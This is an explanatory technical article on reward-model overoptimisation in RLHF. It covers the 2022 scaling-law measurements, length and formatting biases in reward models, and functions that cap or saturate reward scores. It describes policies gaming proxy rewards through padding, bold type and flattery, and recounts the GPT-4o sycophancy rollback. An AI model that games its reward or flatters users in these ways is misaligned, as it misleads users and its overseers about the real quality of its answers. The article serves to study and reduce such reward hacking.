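# Bounded reward scores and reward-model overoptimisation

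## What is a reward model, and what goes wrong when a model is trained too hard against it?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to show how good the response is. Developers train it on judgements, by people or other AI systems, about which of two responses is better. They then use its scores to train a language model, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers call the score a proxy reward because it stands in, imperfectly, for the quality that people want. Training for a higher score improves the answers up to a point, after which the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. This is called overoptimisation. One remedy is to bound the score, so that it rises little or not at all beyond some level.

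A public example came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update three days later because the model flattered users and agreed with nearly anything. According to OpenAI's account, which Lambert discusses in *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this signal outweighed the main rewards during training. The new version did well on the usual benchmarks, and users in trial comparisons preferred it. Expert testers reported that it "felt off", but OpenAI had no deployment test that tracked flattery.

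### From preference pairs to a score

Developers start with a reference model, a language model that already follows instructions, usually because they have trained it on example answers. They sample two responses, y and y′, from this model for the same prompt x, and an annotator marks the better one. Thousands of such pairs make up the preference data. The reward model is typically a language model too, with an added output layer that produces one number, r(x, y), for a prompt and response.

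A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to choices:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 point gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities match the annotators' choices as closely as possible.

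The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every response's score changes no predicted choice, so the data cannot determine where zero lies. Training does not set an upper limit on r either. For each pair, it reduces −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is 0.127 at a lead of 2 points, 0.018 at a lead of 4 and 0.0003 at a lead of 8, but never reaches zero. If annotators always prefer one response to another, a wider lead therefore always fits slightly better. If they disagree, the best lead is finite (1 point if 73% of them choose the same response), but finite leads can still add up along a chain of ever better responses.

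The missing anchor can cause errors even when the reward model fits its data perfectly. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, Apple, 2026) gives a simple construction. Suppose annotators compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. If we add some amount M to the score of every helpful answer and subtract M from the score of every refusal, every difference the annotators judged stays the same, so the model fits the data equally well however large M is. With a large M, the reward model places every helpful answer far above every refusal, although no annotator compared the two. This proves that the fitting procedure allows errors of any size, but it doesn't show how large they are in the reward models that companies use.

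### Optimising against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which requires no further training. The reference model generates n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Each answer therefore takes n times as much computation to generate.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model under training, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers usually add a charge for moving away from the reference model, and so the policy, π, is trained to maximise

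E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses, and the second is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the reference model, π_ref. To compute it, one draws responses from the policy and averages log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), the log of how many times more probable each response has become. The result is zero if nothing has changed, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The coefficient β is the amount subtracted from the objective for each nat. The lower β is, the further the policy can move from the reference model to get a higher score.

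The penalty is useful because a reward model learns from a limited sample of responses, often written by the reference model or a similar one, and its scores are unreliable on very different text. Best-of-n has no β, but it also shifts the distribution of responses away from the reference model's. The standard formula for the distance is KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives 1.4 nats for ten samples and 5.9 for a thousand, so the distance grows slowly with n.

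Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from the similar problem of overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy achieves higher proxy rewards even on prompts it has not seen before, but those rewards no longer reflect what users want. Testing on new prompts with the same reward model will therefore not reveal the problem.

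### The 2022 measurements

Detecting overoptimisation requires a measure of quality separate from the proxy reward, and asking people to judge thousands of responses at every stage of training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. They left out the KL penalty in all but one set of runs.

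The proxy score went on climbing. The gold score rose, levelled off and fell, and two short formulas described it well. Both use the distance d = √KL, the square root of the divergence from the initial policy:

- for best-of-n, R(d) = d(α_bon − β_bon · d)
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α_RL − β_RL · log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting point. The α coefficients describe how quickly the gold reward improves at first, and the β coefficients describe how strongly it later declines. (These β coefficients are unrelated to the β that sets the weight of the KL penalty.) The researchers derived the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula correctly predicted the new results, which is a stronger test than fitting data they already had. The reinforcement learning formula has a known flaw near the origin, where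 its slope is infinite.

To show the shape of the curve, this example uses α_bon = 1 and β_bon = 0.3, which were chosen for easy arithmetic and not fitted to any model.

| Samples (n) | KL in nats | d | Gold reward gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

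The first ten samples give most of the benefit. The benefit peaks at d = α_bon / (2β_bon), which is 43 samples here, and four fifths of that gain is lost by 60,000 samples. At a million samples the formula gives a negative number, so users would be better off with a single unselected response, even though the reward model's score would have risen throughout.

Larger proxy reward models did better. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could hold α_RL constant and capture the effect of size with β_RL alone, which fell as the proxy grew. Small changes in β_RL have a large effect because the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α_RL at 1, lowering β_RL from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7 nats to 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79 (again with invented values).

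More data also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that, all of them improved, the larger ones generally faster. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference. Larger policies seemed neither more nor less prone to overoptimisation. When policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters were compared, the larger one gained less from optimisation, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy.

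In these experiments, the standard KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL distance from the initial policy, but it did not measurably improve the gold reward at that distance. Its effect was similar to stopping training early. The researchers warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings, so it is a weak reason to drop the penalty, though it gives better reason to doubt that the penalty corrects a faulty score.

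KL distance is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, roughly ten times as much by Lambert's reading of the curves. In plots of gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to the proxy's failures outside its training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the range that annotators saw, and the reward model may go on adding points for length where more length no longer helps. They also consider a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent random noise. Picking high scorers then means picking lucky answers as well as good ones. If the gold reward and the noise both follow bell curves with equal variance, each extra point of proxy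 reward still brings half a point of gold reward on average. Noise of this kind can explain why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward, but not why it falls. The difference matters for bounding a score because a bound acts on high scores, where the failures outside the training data do their damage.

Developers can also try to limit overoptimisation by pausing at intervals to collect new comparisons and train a new reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning implies an extra gain of β_RL · d · log k after k rounds. Gao and colleagues derived this under simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

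The gold reward model was only a model, so the experiment could not measure any gap between its labels and what people want. The conference version of the paper (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) adds that the method gives a lower bound on overoptimisation, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. There is also some evidence from human preferences. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook, describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic split a set of preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. Anthropic then trained a policy against one reward model and used the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements on the first no longer carried over to the second.

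### What later work has changed

The same rise and fall occurs in some newer methods, called direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) replaced the gold reward with the share of comparisons won, as judged by GPT-4. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted their results well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the 2022 formula for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The evidence for the general shape is therefore stronger than the evidence for either exact equation.

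A more direct challenge came in May 2026. Earlier work had suggested that the best achievable gain in reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived an exact expression for a policy that solves the KL-penalised objective perfectly:

gain in reward = β · [KL(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π)].

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the distance from the policy to the reference model and the distance back. The equation holds for any reward and any language model, and the researchers present it as a disproof of the square-root rule.

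That goes further than the theorem, which shows only that the square-root rule is not a general law. Suppose the scores of the reference model's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), which raises the average score by s²/β and leaves the spread unchanged. The divergence is s²/(2β²) in each direction, so the new formula gives a gain of s²/β, which equals the s · √(2KL) given by the square-root rule. The two formulas can differ when the scores are not bell-shaped.

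The formula shows how far the reward being optimised can rise at a given distance, but not whether the answers improve. The same paper shows that errors in the proxy exponentially affect the probabilities in the optimal policy. With β at 0.1, a response that the reward model overrates by one point becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times too probable relative to one that it scores correctly.

In the paper's experiments, best-of-n came much closer to the theoretical limit than reinforcement learning did. On a task about safe responses, the largest possible gain within the range of distances tested was 2.76 points. Best-of-n reached 2.72, while the best runs of two common reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and PPO, reached 2.12 and 2.08. This fits the 2022 observation that reinforcement learning covers more distance for the same gain.

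*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the newest study of the question, also finds a square-root relationship. Assuming bell-shaped gold rewards, it finds that preference data can support a gain of roughly √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Moving further from the reference model therefore helps only until K reaches about log M, and optimising beyond that point risks doing harm. Collecting more data raises this limit slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which increases the achievable gain by only about 40%.

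They tested the dependence on data using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell them apart. The results for larger proxies favoured the square root when the labels had no noise. The experiments used best-of-n and an idealised reweighting of sampled responses, so it is still unknown whether the rule holds for policies trained by reinforcement learning, or for human labels. Neither 2026 paper gives a reason to doubt that the gold reward can fall while the proxy reward rises.

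### Bounds, caps and saturation

The KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, but it doesn't change the reward score, as bounding does. A bound is any limit on the reward that a response can earn.

A cap is a hard bound that gives the policy the smaller of the raw score r and a fixed value c. With a cap of 5, a raw score of 4 earns 4, and raw scores of 6 and 60 both earn 5. Saturation is a soft bound, under which each further increase in the raw score adds less than the one before. For example, raw scores of 1, 2 and 3 might earn 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, approaching 1 without reaching it. Unlike a cap, which treats all scores above c as equal, saturation still ranks a better-scoring response above a worse one, though by a shrinking margin. Preference data do not fix a zero point, so someone must choose one before a cap of 5 has a definite meaning.

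Developers can apply either kind of bound to the whole score of a response or to the credit for one feature within it, and the results differ. For example, a reward model might give up to 5 points for accuracy and half a point for each phrase in bold type. An answer with no points for accuracy and twenty bold phrases would score 10, while a fully accurate answer in plain type would score 5. A cap of 5 on the whole score would give both answers the same score, so the twenty bold phrases would still earn as much as complete accuracy. A cap of 1 point on the credit for bold type would leave the accurate answer at 5 and cut the other to 1.

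The second cap, on bold type alone, gives the better ranking, but someone has to notice that the reward model over-rewards bold type and be able to measure how much of the score comes from it. This cap also does nothing if the policy finds some other feature that the reward model over-rewards. A cap on the whole score limits the reward from every flaw, including flaws that nobody has found, but it also limits the reward for real improvements.

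## Why does a reward model pay more for more of the same?

Ordinary preference data can teach a reward model to give half a point for every bold phrase, as in the last example, though probably nobody decided that bold type was worth that much. When people slightly favour answers with a little more bold type, training turns that preference into a positive slope, so each further bold phrase adds to the score. Few training pairs include an answer that lost because it had far too much bold type, so the reward model has little evidence of where the slope should end.

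### A toy case

Suppose every answer in the training pairs has 0 to 3 bold phrases. The two answers in each pair are equally good, but one has an extra bold phrase, and annotators choose that answer 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a score difference of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405 points. A reward model therefore fits the data perfectly if it gives 0.405 points for each of the first three phrases.

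The data leave the credit for a fourth phrase open. These three reward functions agree on every training pair:

| Bold phrases | Straight line | Flat after 3 | Falling after 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 8 | 3.24 | 1.22 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 8.11 | 1.22 | −2.18 |

Suppose annotators choose a correct answer over a wrong one 95% of the time, which makes correctness worth 2.94 points. Within the training range, bold type cannot make up for an error, because three bold phrases add only 1.22 points. On the straight line, eight phrases are enough to outweigh the error, and a wrong answer with 20 scores over 5 points more than a correct answer with none. Testing the reward model on new pairs with 0 to 3 phrases would not reveal this problem, because all three functions predict the same choices in that range.

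A policy can reach 20 phrases quite easily. Suppose only bold type affects the score, and the number of bold phrases in the reference model's answers follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts, with an average of 1. With the straight-line function, the optimal policy reweights answers by e^(r/β), which raises the average to e^(0.405/β), or about 20 when β is 0.135. With the function that is flat after 3, the average is only 3.1, even though the annotators' preference is 60 to 40 in both cases.

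A few comparisons involving overloaded answers would help, but their effect depends on how flexible the reward model is. Suppose we add ten pairs to 1,000 of the original ones, and in each new pair an answer with 3 bold phrases beats an equally good one with 20. If the reward model can only fit a straight line, the best slope drops from 0.405 to about 0.02, because a wrong prediction across a gap of 17 phrases is penalised so heavily. This removes the excess credit at 20 phrases, but also nearly all the credit for the first three. A reward model that can fit a curve can remove the excess and still give credit for the first three.

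### Why the slope can continue

Real reward models can learn nonlinear relationships, but their last step is usually linear. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) writes the score as r = w·h + b, where h is the list of numbers the network uses to represent the prompt and response, w is a list of fixed weights and b is a constant. If one direction in h tracks the amount of bold type, each equal step in that direction changes the score by the same amount.

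*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) lists weights of this kind for individual features. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into features that people can more easily interpret. One feature, active on text offering guidance and support, has a weight of +0.00036. With a fixed weight, a feature's contribution to the score is proportional to the network's internal measure of that feature, but not necessarily to the number of times it appears in the text. The earlier layers may respond less to the twentieth bold phrase than to the second. The design therefore makes it easy for the model to learn to keep raising the score as a feature is repeated, but does not guarantee that it will.

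Experiments outside language show how badly a learned reward can extrapolate. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes training a new agent to play an Atari game using a frozen reward model. The predicted score rose during training while the real game score plummeted. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) compared a larger and a smaller reward network. The larger one was closer to the true reward on situations seen in reward learning, but much further from it on those the agent reached in reinforcement learning.

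For language models, Gao and colleagues found that the proxy reward eventually grew roughly in line with √KL as the policy moved away from its starting point. A continuing slope would produce this growth, but they measured the whole score, so their result does not show which features raised it.

### How much of the gain was length?

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the contribution of one feature, length. The study trained 7-billion-parameter language models on three datasets with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. WebGPT contains long, human-labelled answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogues with automatically generated preferences. After training, the average response had grown from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

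The researchers then sorted responses from before and after training by length, into bands 20 tokens wide. Length could explain little of any rise in reward within a band. The rest of the gain came from responses shifting into longer bands.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer wins | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
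| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The WebGPT dataset had the weakest preference for longer answers, yet the reward model trained on it had the strongest correlation with length, and almost all of the reward gain came from longer responses. Less of the gain came from length for Stack, which may be partly because its answers had nearly reached the limit on response length before training.

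The researchers also tracked how each reward model learned its training pairs. For most pairs, the two answers' scores stayed nearly equal. Where the scores differed widely, the reward model usually favoured the longer answer, even when annotators had chosen the shorter one. A preference for length seems to be easy to learn from data in which quality is hard to predict.

Imbalanced data explains only part of the effect. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the pairs so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation between length and reward disappeared on WebGPT and Stack but remained at 0.62 on RLCD. On WebGPT, balancing also lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. Apparently, much of what that model had learned about human preferences was their association with length.

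In another experiment, the researchers replaced the learned reward with one based on length alone: 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is a target length. Policies trained on this reward beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on the learned rewards won 58%, 58% and 63%. Choosing the longest of eight responses did worse on all three datasets, so training on the length reward must have changed more than length. Language models judged the comparisons and may themselves favour longer answers, so the result raises doubts about both the learned rewards and the measure of improvement.

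### Bold type, lists and exclamation marks

Emphasis and layout show the same pattern. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took responses containing a format, removed it and had seven preference models compare the two versions, using 200 pairs for each format. (A preference model is any model that judges which response is better, including reward models.) An unbiased model would choose the version with the format about 50% of the time.

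| Preference model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% | 81% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99% | 89% | 97% | 78% |
| Pairwise-model | 97% | 94% | 71% | 64% |
| FsfairX | 96% | 69% | 15% | 29% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 51% | 55% | 35% |
| OffsetBias | 78% | 84% | 28% | 38% |
| Zephyr | 38% | 50% | 27% | 72% |

Six of the seven reward models strongly favoured bold type, but their scores for emojis and exclamation marks varied. The slope therefore depends on the reward model and can be negative. Human preferences in the underlying data were weaker. In about 50,000 comparisons by users of the chatbot-comparison site Chatbot Arena, exclamation marks appeared in 18.5% of the preferred responses and 15.8% of the others.

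Zhang and colleagues also showed that a small amount of data can create such a bias. They trained a reward model on pairs after removing every example with bold type or lists, and it chose the version with a list 51% of the time. When they added pairs in which the version with a list always won, equal to 0.7% of the dataset, that rose to 77.5%. Adding the same proportion of pairs favouring bold type raised the rate at which the model chose bold from 57.5% to 88%.

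Policies trained against the biased reward models used more of these formats. The effect was stronger when the policy kept generating new responses for the reward model to score than when it learned from a fixed set. The researchers' explanation is that changing the format is much easier than improving the content. However, they compared responses with some bold type to responses with none, so their results do not show how a twentieth bold phrase affects the score.

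*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences in training data more directly with those of the resulting models. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers to add more of a feature while changing as little else as possible, and collected judgements from people and models on the same pairs.

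The models favoured the version with a list 89.5% of the time. Across the five features tested (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. The human figures come from only 100 pairs per feature, with three judgements per pair. A strong preference in a model is not always an error, since reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of the pairs testing lists. They disagreed on more than half of those testing jargon or vagueness.

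### Repeated text and yes-or-no features

Repetition is an exception. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs, 2024) examined a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on preference data from Anthropic, removing features from its internal activity and recording how the score changed. Two features that were active on repeated text lowered the score. Removing them raised the score of exact repeats most and of paraphrases only slightly. The penalty seems to depend more on wording than on meaning, so a policy could avoid most of it by rephrasing the same point.

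Other features raised the score for phrases that didn't help the reader. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France increased its reward. So did flattering users by telling them that they were right and the model was wrong.

The reward model may have learned such features from how often a phrase appeared in rejected versus preferred answers in its training data. It lowered the score for both "I don't know" and web addresses. A reader of the study found 230 pairs in which "I don't know" appeared only in the rejected answer and 165 in which it appeared only in the preferred one. For web addresses, the counts were 940 and 199. The model was weak even at the time of the study, and Riggs tested it on short examples, so newer reward models may not have the same features.

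To measure many features at once, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used GPT-4 to label the answers in 160,800 preference pairs, marking 19 features as present or absent. They then used regression to estimate how many points each feature added when the others stayed the same, and called this estimate the feature imprint. They did this for a reward model before and after its training on these pairs.

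The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09 points, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so training can reduce the reward for style as well as increase it. But a yes-or-no label gives only the average difference in reward between having a feature and not having it. We can't tell from the eloquence imprint whether a response that is twice as eloquent scores higher, which someone setting a cap would need to know.

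### Do current reward models still have these slopes?

Many reward models give higher scores for more of the same feature, though the evidence on length has become more mixed. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested reward models with 2, 7 and 70 billion parameters on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of the answers. The models chose the better answer in 87%, 88% and 93% of pairs when it also had the more elaborate style, but in only 46%, 50% and 52% when the worse answer had the more elaborate style. Size alone had not solved the problem, since even the largest model's accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points.

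The same model did much better on another benchmark, RewardBench. It was right on 96.7% of the pairs where the better answer was longer and 95.7% of the pairs where it was shorter. A reward model can therefore appear free of length bias on one benchmark and still depend heavily on style on another.

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues reported testing five reward models on pairs of answers where real users had preferred the shorter or plainer one. Each model agreed with the users on between 20% and 51% of the pairs, and four of the five did worse than chance. The researchers chose these pairs because style and preference conflicted, so the figures do not show how often the models err in ordinary use.

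Attempts to remove length bias have sometimes reversed it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school maths problems with three kinds of answer: a correct one averaging 171 words, a wrong one averaging 184 and a padded correct one averaging 477. An unbiased model would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, trained on data selected to remove the preference for length, chose it less often when it was padded. Capping the credit for length would not help these newer models, because they already penalise length.

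Some evidence suggests that reward rises less steeply with length. *PIKA* (2025) examined 5,000 prompts with five responses each. The highest-reward responses were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the correlation between length and reward was 0.31. The longest response had the highest reward on 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. This preference is mild, but so was the 60% preference in the toy case. Its effect on a trained policy depends on whether reward keeps rising with length for much longer responses.

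A slope measured on one set of responses may not hold on another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward's reliance on a set of features as the coefficients of the linear formula that best approximates the reward on a given set of responses. These coefficients can change with the responses, even though the reward model stays the same. An estimate made on ordinary answers with two or three bold phrases may therefore be wrong for the answers a trained policy produces.

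### Which shape of credit suits which feature?

How much credit a feature should get depends on how it relates to quality. Some features, like an irrelevant "No problem!" at the end of an answer, are worthless in any amount and should get no credit. A cap limits the damage, but the policy can still increase its reward by adding the feature until the reward reaches the cap.

Other features are useful up to a point. A few bold phrases can help a reader find the main points, but bold type throughout an answer emphasises nothing. The reward for such features should rise and then level off, or fall if excess makes the answer worse. A reward that levels off gives nothing extra for going from 3 bold phrases to 20, but does not penalise the increase. The length reward used by Singhal and colleagues does penalise excess. With a target of 156 tokens, a response of that length scores 1, while responses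 of 78 and 234 tokens both score 0.5. The best target varies with the prompt, since a request for a date needs a shorter answer than a request for a tutorial.

A feature may also accompany quality without contributing to it. For example, thorough answers tend to be long because they contain more information, but padding an answer does not make it more thorough. Ideally, the reward model would credit the information, not the length. If it cannot detect the information reliably, length is still a useful clue, and removing its influence can make the scores less accurate, as may have happened on WebGPT. Saturation is a reasonable compromise because it preserves the clue at ordinary lengths and limits what the policy can gain by padding.

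Preference data alone often cannot show which of these descriptions fits. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are held fixed. They note that length is hard to classify because it can be linked to quality in several ways at once.

A more direct test is to change only the feature and ask people to compare the two versions, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. Their results suggest that list formatting has some value of its own. Jargon seems more like a feature that accompanies quality. Annotators chose answers with jargon slightly more often in the original data, but when a rewrite added jargon, people liked it much less than the models did. However, one rewritten version tests only one amount of a feature. To decide where to cap bold type, developers would need people to compare the same answer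 with, say, 3, 8 and 20 bold phrases.

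## Which functions are used to bound a whole score?

A function that bounds a whole score acts on the score alone, so no one has to measure individual features. Engineers limited rewards this way before anyone trained language models on human preferences.

### Reward clipping in Atari games

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained neural networks to play seven Atari games. The reward at each step was the change in the game score. Because scores differ greatly in size between games, the researchers replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. This limited the size of the corrections to the network and made it easier to use one learning rate for all the games. They warned that the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. Later versions clipped rewards to the range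 from −1 to 1, which has the same effect when points come in whole numbers.

Clipping also changes the goal, as van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. If every reward counts as 1, the best agent collects as many rewards as it can, whatever their size. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, but the agent trained on clipped rewards got the same credit for a ghost as for a pellet and did not favour ghosts. The researchers replaced clipping with Pop-Art, which rescales what the network learns to predict using a running mean and standard deviation. The agent trained with Pop-Art learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

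The agent with Pop-Art did at least as well as the agent trained on clipped rewards in 32 of 57 games. Its average score was 34% higher, but the median difference was only 0.4%, so a minority of games accounted for most of the gain. In Time Pilot, the agent with Pop-Art rushed to shoot a mothership, which earned many points and ended the level. The agent trained on clipped rewards ignored the mothership, shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. According to *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), clipping can work well when the number of rewards is a good guide to the real goal, but can otherwise lead to poor behaviour.

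This objection applies differently to language models. Clipping an Atari score discards correct information, because the score is the true goal. A reward model's highest scores are often its least reliable, so bounding them also discards errors. An Atari agent also receives many rewards in a game, and their total can still grow after each one is clipped. A language model usually receives one score for a whole response, so bounding that score limits the response's total reward, apart from the KL penalty.

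### Removing a bound in Llama 2

Meta instead removed the bounds on reward scores when it trained its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) gives the reward models' scores as numbers between 0 and 1, produced by the sigmoid function σ from the Bradley–Terry formula. Before reinforcement learning, the developers reversed the sigmoid with the logit function, log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999, which are almost equal, become 4.6 and 6.9. They then whitened the results, which normally means rescaling them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

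They did this to make training more stable and to balance the reward against the KL penalty. They also used a more general reward model, trained on public data, to check that their reward scores had not drifted away from human preferences. They reported no such drift so far and suggested that repeated updates to the models may have helped. Llama 2 therefore shows that developers can train a useful model without a bounded reward, at least if they keep collecting new preference data.

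### The main functions

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares many of the functions in the table below. In the formulas, r is the raw score and r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt, so r − r_ref is the centred reward. The symbols μ, s, r_min and r_max stand for the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of the scores seen so far in training.

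| Function | Formula | Upper limit | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | min(r, B) | B | none |
| Clipping | r, kept between μ − s and μ + s | μ + s | μ − s |
| Min-max rescaling | (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min) | 1 | 0 |
| Mean-standard-deviation scaling | (r − μ) / s | none fixed | none fixed |
| Hyperbolic tangent | tanh(r) or tanh(r − r_ref) | 1 | −1 |
| Rank | share of reference responses scoring no higher than r | 1 | 0 |
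| Preference as Reward (PAR) | average of σ(r − r_ref) over reference responses | 1 | 0 |
| Log-sigmoid-centred transform (LSC) | log σ(r − r_ref) | 0 | none |

The simplest function is a cap, which Fu and colleagues tried at B = 5. A single cap on raw scores can affect prompts very differently, because preference data determine only the differences between responses to the same prompt. If ordinary answers to one prompt score about 6, they all earn 5 and the policy gets no extra reward for improving on them. If ordinary answers to another prompt score about −3, the cap has no effect until an answer scores 8 points higher than that. Capping the centred reward avoids this problem.

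Clipping sets an upper and a lower limit, but both move with the mean score. If the limits are one standard deviation from the mean, a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 give an upper limit of 3. If training raises the mean to 6 and the standard deviation stays the same, the upper limit rises to 8. Clipping therefore restrains unusually high scores at any one moment, but does little to stop the policy's scores from rising together over a long run. It also affects many ordinary responses. If scores follow a bell curve, about 16% lie above the upper limit and another 16% below the lower one.

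Min-max rescaling keeps every reward between 0 and 1 without saturating. The highest score so far becomes 1, and equal differences in raw score produce equal differences in reward. If scores range from −2 to 6, a score of 4 becomes a reward of 0.75. If a response then scores 14, a score of 4 becomes only 0.375, because each raw point now adds half as much to the reward.

Mean-standard-deviation scaling generally has no fixed limit, so a response 20 standard deviations above the mean earns 20. Some versions do have a bound. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that the scaled value is bounded if the running mean and standard deviation already include the new value, because an extreme value also raises the standard deviation. When each new value has a weight of 0.0001 in the running statistics, the scaled value always stays between −100 and 100. This protects the network from enormous updates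 but does little to restrain a policy.

The hyperbolic tangent is a rescaled and shifted sigmoid, because tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1. It is four times as steep at zero and runs from −1 to 1. Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change which policy is best, so the two functions differ in practice only in their steepness and in the size of the reward relative to the KL penalty.

### Why shrinking a reward can look like bounding it

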